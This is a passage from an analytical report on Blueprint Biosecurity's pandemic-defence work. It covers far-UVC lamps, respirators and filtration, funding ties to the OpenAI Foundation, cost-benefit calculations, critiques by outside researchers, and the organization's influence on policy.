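Scharfman and Strahle drew on both earlier texts for BlueDot's October 2026 strategy, in which respirators and clean air fit the Withstand layer. They add two supporting layers, field-building and policy, to the four layers of defence because they think the main shortage is of teams to do the work. BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity* course offers "Pandemic-proof PPE" and "Biohardening indoor spaces" as options in its unit on blocking transmission and doesn't rank them.

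The broad agreement among these texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from the same small community. Esvelt thanked Snyder-Beattie for discussions, SecureBio calls "Delay, Detect, Defend" its founding framework, and BlueDot has produced an audio version of "The Four Pillars" for its students. Support from outside this community would count for more. *Reinforcing biosecurity*, from the European think tank CFG, recommends far-UVC, elastomeric respirators and glycol vapours, the same three technologies Blueprint works on.

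### Extreme risks and ordinary winters

Health officials usually judge a measure by how much illness it prevents, while effective altruists who focus on extreme risks judge it by how much it lowers the chance of a disaster from which civilization might never recover. Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1 to 3 percent chance that a biological catastrophe will wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, the host said that Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could at least halve the risk.

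Taken at face value, those figures imply that the plan would avoid 40 to 120 million expected deaths (half of 1 to 3 percent of eight billion people), without counting future generations. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the early work on the first three pillars would cost under $1 billion. But almost the whole result depends on two judgments that nobody can check against data. A reader who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller would expect the plan to save 40,000 to 120,000 lives. That might still justify some of the spending, but the comparison with ordinary health programs would be much closer.

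This way of thinking favours stockpiling respirators. Reusable ones can last more than a decade in storage, and a government can buy them without persuading anyone to wear one before they are needed. The stockpile does nothing for public health while it sits unused, but it might keep the water supply running in an emergency.

Clean air suits everyday infections better than respirators do, since few people will wear a respirator all winter to avoid a cold. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the US about $300 billion in 2017, or about $2,000 per worker, and hopes employers will pay for lamps to reduce that loss. At the prices he quoted in 2022, the lamps would have cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker each year, assuming ten square metres of floor per worker, so most employers would have needed a much lower price. *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026)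 announced Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic initiative that aims to end colds and flu by supporting air cleaning and broad-spectrum preventatives. The initiative is modelled on the clean water and medicines that made cholera and typhoid rare in much of the world.

Success against everyday illness would look different from success against a catastrophic pandemic. A lamp that halved flu infections in an office would please an employer, but might barely slow a pathogen as contagious as measles. A trial can test within a few winters whether the lamps reduce everyday illness, but nobody can run a trial of a civilization-ending pandemic. The two goals can still support each other, because lamps bought to prevent ordinary illness would already be installed when a worse pathogen arrived.

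Blueprint describes its work broadly enough to cover both natural and engineered pandemics. Its mission statement, on the website of the Global Health Technologies Coalition, is to help "prevent, mitigate, and suppress pandemics" and mentions neither AI nor engineered threats. In its 2026 call for detection proposals, Blueprint refers to outbreaks "naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate in origin", but also lists novel and engineered pathogens among the "key drivers of pandemic risk". That is closer to Esvelt's view than to a flu campaign's, although Blueprint doesn't claim that engineered threats matter most. The breadth is useful because Blueprint needs hospitals and schools to install its lamps, and many of them will care more about absences than about bioterrorism.

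### Money from the OpenAI Foundation

AI developers now have their own reasons to pay for biological defence. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, has an "AI resilience" program. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures among the technologies the foundation wants to strengthen. When he wrote, the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, a total that also covered cybersecurity, AI model safety and young people's use of AI.

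OpenAI the company has different priorities. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is mostly about giving trusted scientists access to the company's models, speeding up medicines and building early-warning systems. Respirators and clean air appear in one short paragraph, as things AI might help develop.

In August 2026, the foundation gave SecureBio's detection division $17.2 million. SecureBio plans to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three, process more sequencing data, and add three cities to its nasal-swab program. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised 11 days sooner comes when about one-thirteenth as many people have caught the disease. The extra time could determine whether stockpiled respirators reach workers soon enough to protect them.

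The grant could also compromise the independence of SecureBio's AI division, which tests OpenAI's models for biological risk. The foundation and OpenAI have almost the same board, and the grant is more than twice SecureBio's 2024 revenue. Evaluators might soften their criticism to protect their colleagues' next grant, even if nobody asked them to.

SecureBio replies that the two divisions have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, that only the detection division may spend the money, and that the grant doesn't restrict what anyone at SecureBio may publish. The best evidence for this is the critical GPT-5.5 report, which the evaluators released while the grant was pending. But that is one case, and a gradual drift towards leniency would be hard to spot from outside. OpenAI also paid for that evaluation, as AI companies usually do, which ties the evaluators to OpenAI more directly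 than the grant does.

Another worry is that better defences might encourage AI companies to relax their own safeguards. The detection grant can't justify relaxing them, because an early warning doesn't prevent an attack and only helps if somebody can act on it.

There is no documented grant to Blueprint from OpenAI or its foundation. Blueprint's named donors, such as Longview Philanthropy, include no AI companies, though some of its money came anonymously through donor-advised funds. Blueprint works on two of the technologies that Zaremba names, so it would be a natural candidate for a grant.

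### Can physical defences keep up?

Scharfman and Strahle acknowledge that an AI model can improve in months and reach millions of people at once, while factories, stockpiles and ventilation systems take years to build. The usual reply is that a good barrier doesn't have to change as fast as the threat. A filter catches particles by their physical properties, so it needs no update when somebody designs a new virus. Society has to build the defence only once, but must do so before it is needed.

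That reply works better for some defences than for others. Factories already make reusable respirators, and the US produces enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floorspace continuously, according to *The Four Pillars*, though the chemical's safety and effectiveness need more study. Far-UVC lamps have to be installed building by building, and Esvelt thought that light-emitting diodes at these wavelengths would need to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete commercially. According to a CGSR workshop report (2026), the technologies for a strong biological defence are "now largely available", but nobody has joined them into a layered system. If so, the delay is largely a matter of money and organization, and governments can shorten it.

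A different objection is that attackers need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover everything. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* uses this argument to reject the idea that AI will favour defence overall. The argument is more persuasive for vaccines, where one well-chosen change to a virus might defeat years of work, than for filters, because changing a pathogen's genes doesn't give it a new way through the material. The weak points of respirators are leaking seals and people who take them off to eat or refuse to wear them.

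An epidemic also needs more than one successful infection. Suppose each case would infect R₀ other people without any barriers, a share c of those infections would happen in places with barriers, and the barriers stop a fraction e of them. Each case then infects

R = R₀ × (1 − c × e)

people, and the outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. With an R₀ of 3, the barriers have to stop two-thirds of all infections. With an R₀ of 15, roughly that of measles, they have to stop more than 93 percent. Coverage can matter more than strength. If 60 percent of infections happened in offices and schools, perfect lamps there would still leave an R of 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing through homes. Clean air in public buildings could therefore contain some pandemics and only slow others, which is a good reason to combine it with respirators and early warning.

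Hypothetical mirror-image bacteria would be even harder to defend against. They might persist in soil and dust, which cannot be masked as an infected person can, so Snyder-Beattie is less confident that a protection factor of 100 would be enough outdoors.

Air cleaning also does nothing about pathogens that don't spread through the air. Esvelt uses HIV to show how much harm a slow, hidden infection can do, and proposes lamps as a defence against subtle pathogens, but lamps would not have stopped HIV. They also would not stop crop diseases or most infections spread by food, water, insects or blood. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 95 percent of biological risk to attacks on people and less than 5 percent to attacks on agriculture. This personal estimate doesn't separate airborne attacks on people from other attacks on people. Detection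 is the Blueprint program best suited to these other threats, because sequencing can find a pathogen in wastewater or blood however it spreads.

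## How outsiders judge its work and influence

Few people without ties to Blueprint have published assessments of it. Most of the praise comes from its funders, and many of the scientists best placed to assess its far-UVC work have received funding from it. Critics mostly write about far-UVC light rather than Blueprint, but their doubts apply directly to its best-developed program.

### Founders Pledge's recommendation and its doubts

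Founders Pledge recommends Blueprint to donors as "among the best organizations we have found" working on global catastrophic biological risks. It cites a very capable team, Swett's record on the Apollo Program, room to spend more money, and a strategy that meets all its criteria for high-impact biosecurity work. It also interviewed biosecurity experts, who praised Blueprint's focus on catastrophic pandemics and its ability to shape policy discussions.

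The recommendation is undated, but Founders Pledge wrote it while still expecting the far-UVC Blueprint to come out in fall 2024. Most of the results didn't exist yet, so Founders Pledge was judging the people and the plan. It is also one of Blueprint Biosecurity's donors, and it doesn't name the experts, so readers can't check their ties.

Its own researchers had been less enthusiastic about the technology. In late 2023 they posted a long investigation of germicidal ultraviolet on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether people were overhyping far-UVC. They worried that biosecurity funders were biased towards exciting new lamps when an older kind already worked. For decades, hospitals and schools have mounted conventional 254-nanometre lamps high in rooms, where they disinfect the air above people's heads without shining on them.

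The researchers guessed that far-UVC would cut transmission by 70 to 90 percent and the older lamps by 60 to 80 percent. Those ranges overlap, and the older lamps were much cheaper. The researchers also saw about a 15 percent chance that far-UVC would have a health risk serious enough to stop its adoption. They worried about its effects on eyes and indoor air, about long-term exposure, and about plastics, which the light can make brittle. A rushed rollout that went wrong might turn the public against every kind of germicidal light. They advised donors not to commit to one wavelength, and their top recommendation was to lobby for large government studies of how much these lamps reduce disease.

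That last recommendation is close to Blueprint's own plan, perhaps because Swett and Williamson both advised on the investigation. Brenner also advised on it, and the conclusion was sceptical despite their help.

The most substantial reply came from a contributor to an earlier air-safety report by 1Day Sooner, a pandemic-preparedness nonprofit, and the research group Rethink Priorities. The contributor agreed that donors who pay for installations should be neutral about wavelength, but thought far-UVC safety research needed donors because the market is too small to fund it. They admitted some bias, since 1Day Sooner seeks philanthropic money for technical research. Another reader noticed that a price comparison, $14 for an hourly air change by ultraviolet against $136 by ventilation, omitted the room size.

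Later work has answered only some of these doubts. Blueprint has commissioned studies of far-UVC's effects on eyes and air chemistry, but the review by Anderson and colleagues, two years on, still found no usable evidence on whether the lamps prevent infections. The cheapest fixtures cost about $500 in 2023, according to the forum post *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*, and a basic lamp still cost $500 in 2026.

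### Lamps or filters?

A more recent dispute is over whether far-UVC is worth buying when filters can clean the same air. Damon Binder argued in 2026 that filters were cheaper. Jeff Kaufman replied in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (2026) that Binder had based his cost estimate on an expensive lamp, understated the noise of filters and overlooked how well far-UVC works in large rooms. Kaufman has worked on pathogen detection at SecureBio, Blueprint's partner on its 2026 call, but his post doesn't assess Blueprint.

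Kaufman calculated that a $500 lamp in a 30-square-metre room would provide the equivalent of 9.8 air changes an hour, averaged over 11,000 hours of use. Including $16.50 of electricity, each hourly air change costs about $53, the same as with the cheapest filter. People tend to turn a loud filter down, and at half speed its cost per air change doubles. For a room eight times as large, Kaufman put the cost per hourly air change at $230 for the lamp and $848 for the filter. The lamp figure seems to leave out the decline in the lamp's output with age. Including that decline raises the figure to about $270, still less than a third of the filter's cost.

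Binder added the cheaper lamp to his analysis. But Kaufman's result has a weakness that matters more for Blueprint than for a dance hall operator. It uses the median for 25 bacteria and viruses, and the individual values range from less than half an air change an hour to 44. Against the hardiest of these microbes, the same lamp in the small room would cost more than $1,300 per air change. A filter catches a particle regardless of which microbe is in it. Nobody can know in advance where a new or engineered pathogen would fall in that range, so "pathogen-agnostic" describes filters more accurately than lamps.

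Other forum posts are less informative. In *Exploring Far-UVC*, Benzo (2025) warmly welcomed the far-UVC Blueprint and encouraged readers to send feedback. Benzo had managed COVID-19 programs for a local health department, but acknowledged relying on Williamson's own article and a quick skim of the report. The post is useful publicity for Blueprint Biosecurity but hardly an assessment of its work.

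### The cost-benefit estimates

Longterm Wiki's machine-written summary of the far-UVC Blueprint gives benefits of 10 times the cost, and potentially 30 to 290 times. The second range matches the result of a separate model of restaurants, offices and waiting rooms in Switzerland during a normal winter, so it may come from there. Swett also described benefit-to-cost ratios "in the tens to hundreds" in an interview with Patrick McKenzie, *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett*.

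Swett also gave enough detail to work through an example. Lamps for a typical classroom cost a little over $1,000 a year, or roughly $30 for each of 30 children. The ratio of benefits to costs is

N × L × f / C,

where N is the number of people in the room, L the yearly cost of respiratory infections per person, f the fraction of those infections that the lamps prevent, and C the yearly cost of the lamps. The $300 billion estimate that Esvelt cites for common infections in the US comes to about $900 per person. McKenzie notes a narrower figure of about $50 billion, which counts only payments by government and insurers, or about $155 per person. With C at $1,000, the ratios are:

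| Infections prevented | At $900 per person | At $155 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 27 | 4.7 |

On the broader count, the lamps pay for themselves if they prevent about 4 percent of the children's infections. This threshold is low, which is why the estimates so easily come out positive. But the ratio of benefits to costs is proportional to f, the share of infections prevented, which nobody has measured. As in the AIR trial, infections caught elsewhere dilute the effect. If children caught 40 percent of their infections in the classroom and the lamps stopped 80 percent of those, f would be 32 percent and the ratio about 9.

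An estimate has to count more benefits to reach a ratio in the hundreds, since even perfect lamps would return only 27 times their cost here. The Swiss model puts a value on years of healthy life, which can raise the total greatly. An estimate could also count the infections that children would have passed on to their families, or the chance of a pandemic. In a severe pandemic, the Swiss model gives ratios in the thousands. All of these may be reasonable to count, but, as Swett acknowledges, a school that pays for the lamps would receive only a small part of the benefit.

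A simulation called helios gives some idea of what f might be across a whole population. *Blueprint final report* describes the simulation, whose makers appear to be the Imperial College London group that Blueprint paid to build an open-source model. They simulated lamps in a random 10 percent of the floor space in schools, workplaces and leisure venues, and assumed the lamps were 80 percent effective there. Yearly infections fell by 8.8 percent for a flu-like virus and 3.7 percent for a COVID-like one. Putting the lamps in the riskiest rooms instead increased the reductions to 15.8 and 5.5 percent.

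The results differ because the COVID-like virus spreads more easily. Multiplying 10 percent coverage by 80 percent effectiveness gives 8 percent, even if nobody were infected at home. The flu-like result is higher because preventing one infection also prevents some later ones. With the COVID-like virus, people who escape infection in one room often catch it in another.

The results are much less encouraging for a new epidemic. With lamps placed at random in 10 percent of the space and 60 percent effective, the COVID-like virus still infected 88.5 percent of the population, down from 89.6 percent, and the peak came two days later. Even with lamps in 80 percent of the space and 80 percent effective, an epidemic still occurred, although targeted lamps could cut its peak by up to about 60 percent. The simulation therefore supports using far-UVC to reduce ordinary illness more than relying on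 it alone to stop a pandemic. It is unclear whether Blueprint used the simulation for the published ratios. The modellers chose the lamps' effectiveness themselves, so their results aren't evidence of it.

### Scientists and the far-UVC Blueprint

The only detailed outside review of the report seems to be by Huang (2025), in *Lighting The Way*. Huang was a doctoral candidate in biodefence at George Mason University, studying how hospitals adopt decontamination technology, and has no evident tie to Blueprint. Huang reviews the report favourably, calling it "a strong and detailed framework", but makes two criticisms.

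One criticism is that the report should say more about drug-resistant germs and hospital-acquired infections. Medicare already has a program that cuts payments to hospitals that do badly on infection control, but it offers no guidance or money for buying something like far-UVC.

Huang's more fundamental criticism is that hospitals already underuse ultraviolet robots, hydrogen peroxide vapour and advanced filters, despite strong evidence that they work. Huang attributes this to fragmented regulation, hesitant purchasing departments, equipment that is awkward to operate and a lack of steady funding. Blueprint plans to win over institutions with better trials, but if Huang is right, those trials could succeed scientifically and most of the lamps could still go unsold. The history of upper-room ultraviolet also supports this view. Huang's expertise is in adoption, though, and Huang accepts in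 the review, without examining the biology, that far-UVC is safe.

No photobiologist or indoor-air chemist seems to have published a direct reply to the report, but work on the same questions supports some of the critics' concerns. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* (Carter, 2025) simulated an occupied classroom with very little ventilation. A 222-nanometre lamp produced ozone, which reacted with people and surfaces to form other chemicals. Ozone rose less with a conventional lamp at 15 times the average intensity, mainly because outdoor air leaked in. Carter concludes that researchers need to weigh the light's health benefits against the harm from pollution, a calculation that the usual cost-benefit ratios leave out.

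Dustin Poppendieck, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, took a similar view in a 2023 talk, *UVC biological vs chemical risk tradeoffs*. According to a forum summary of the talk, the balance between biological and chemical risk depends on how much infection is circulating, how many people use a room, and what they use it for. Poppendieck expected the lamps to be useful in some places but not a "magic bullet". Poppendieck was giving an opinion of the technology, well before Blueprint's report came out.

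Other relevant research comes from people and groups connected to Blueprint. In *Mitigation of Indoor Ozone and Secondary Products from 222 nm Germicidal Ultraviolet*, Tahsini, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whether commercial air cleaners can deal with the ozone. Williamson appears to be a co-author, and Longterm Wiki lists the MIT laboratory behind the study as a Blueprint grantee. In *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies*, Görlitz, Justen and colleagues called for long-term, high-dose trials of the effects on skin and eyes. Justen is now a fellow at Blueprint.

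None of this makes the research wrong, and the insiders have scrutinized the technology. Swett also wants long-term safety studies, even though researchers have already exposed mice to the light for eight hours a day for more than a year. But the field is tiny, and Longterm Wiki's list of grantees also includes Columbia, Penn State, Colorado State and Shimane University in Japan, so a funder would struggle to find a qualified reviewer with no connection to Blueprint.

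### Influence on policy

The best-documented case of influence predates Blueprint. According to Founders Pledge, President Biden's former science adviser credited the Apollo Program as an inspiration for the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan and an $88 billion budget request. Congress never approved the $88 billion. Longterm Wiki overstates the credit by giving it to Swett's own work, when Swett was one of several people behind a commission's report.

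There is no good evidence that Blueprint shaped BREATHE, ARPA-H's indoor-air program, although this is the success it would be easiest to credit to Blueprint. An ARPA-H official attended the February 2024 far-UVC workshop, but ARPA-H launched BREATHE later that year, before the far-UVC Blueprint came out, and the pandemic had given many people reason to care about indoor air.

Agreement from Johns Hopkins is also weak evidence of Blueprint's influence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran that workshop with Blueprint's money, and Swett once held a fellowship there, so its support for far-UVC research isn't independent confirmation. The center's researchers were already calling for better ventilation in schools in 2021, two years before Blueprint existed, so its support doesn't show that Blueprint gave it the idea of cleaning indoor air.

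*Deterrence by Resilience*, the August 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, supports the same broad strategy of layered defences as Blueprint. Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser and could easily have reached that view in government. It is unclear whether Blueprint had any part in the report, or in a 2026 congressional briefing on buildings and biosecurity.

Lobbying is Blueprint's most direct attempt at influence. Blueprint Biosecurity Action, the sister organization that can lobby more freely, spent $170,000 on federal lobbying through September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. That is a small sum by Washington standards, and about 5 percent of the $3.24 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for policy advocacy that May. No law or budget line can yet be traced to the effort. In the clearest federal decision on far-UVC trials since Blueprint published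 its report, the health department stopped the National Academies' study.
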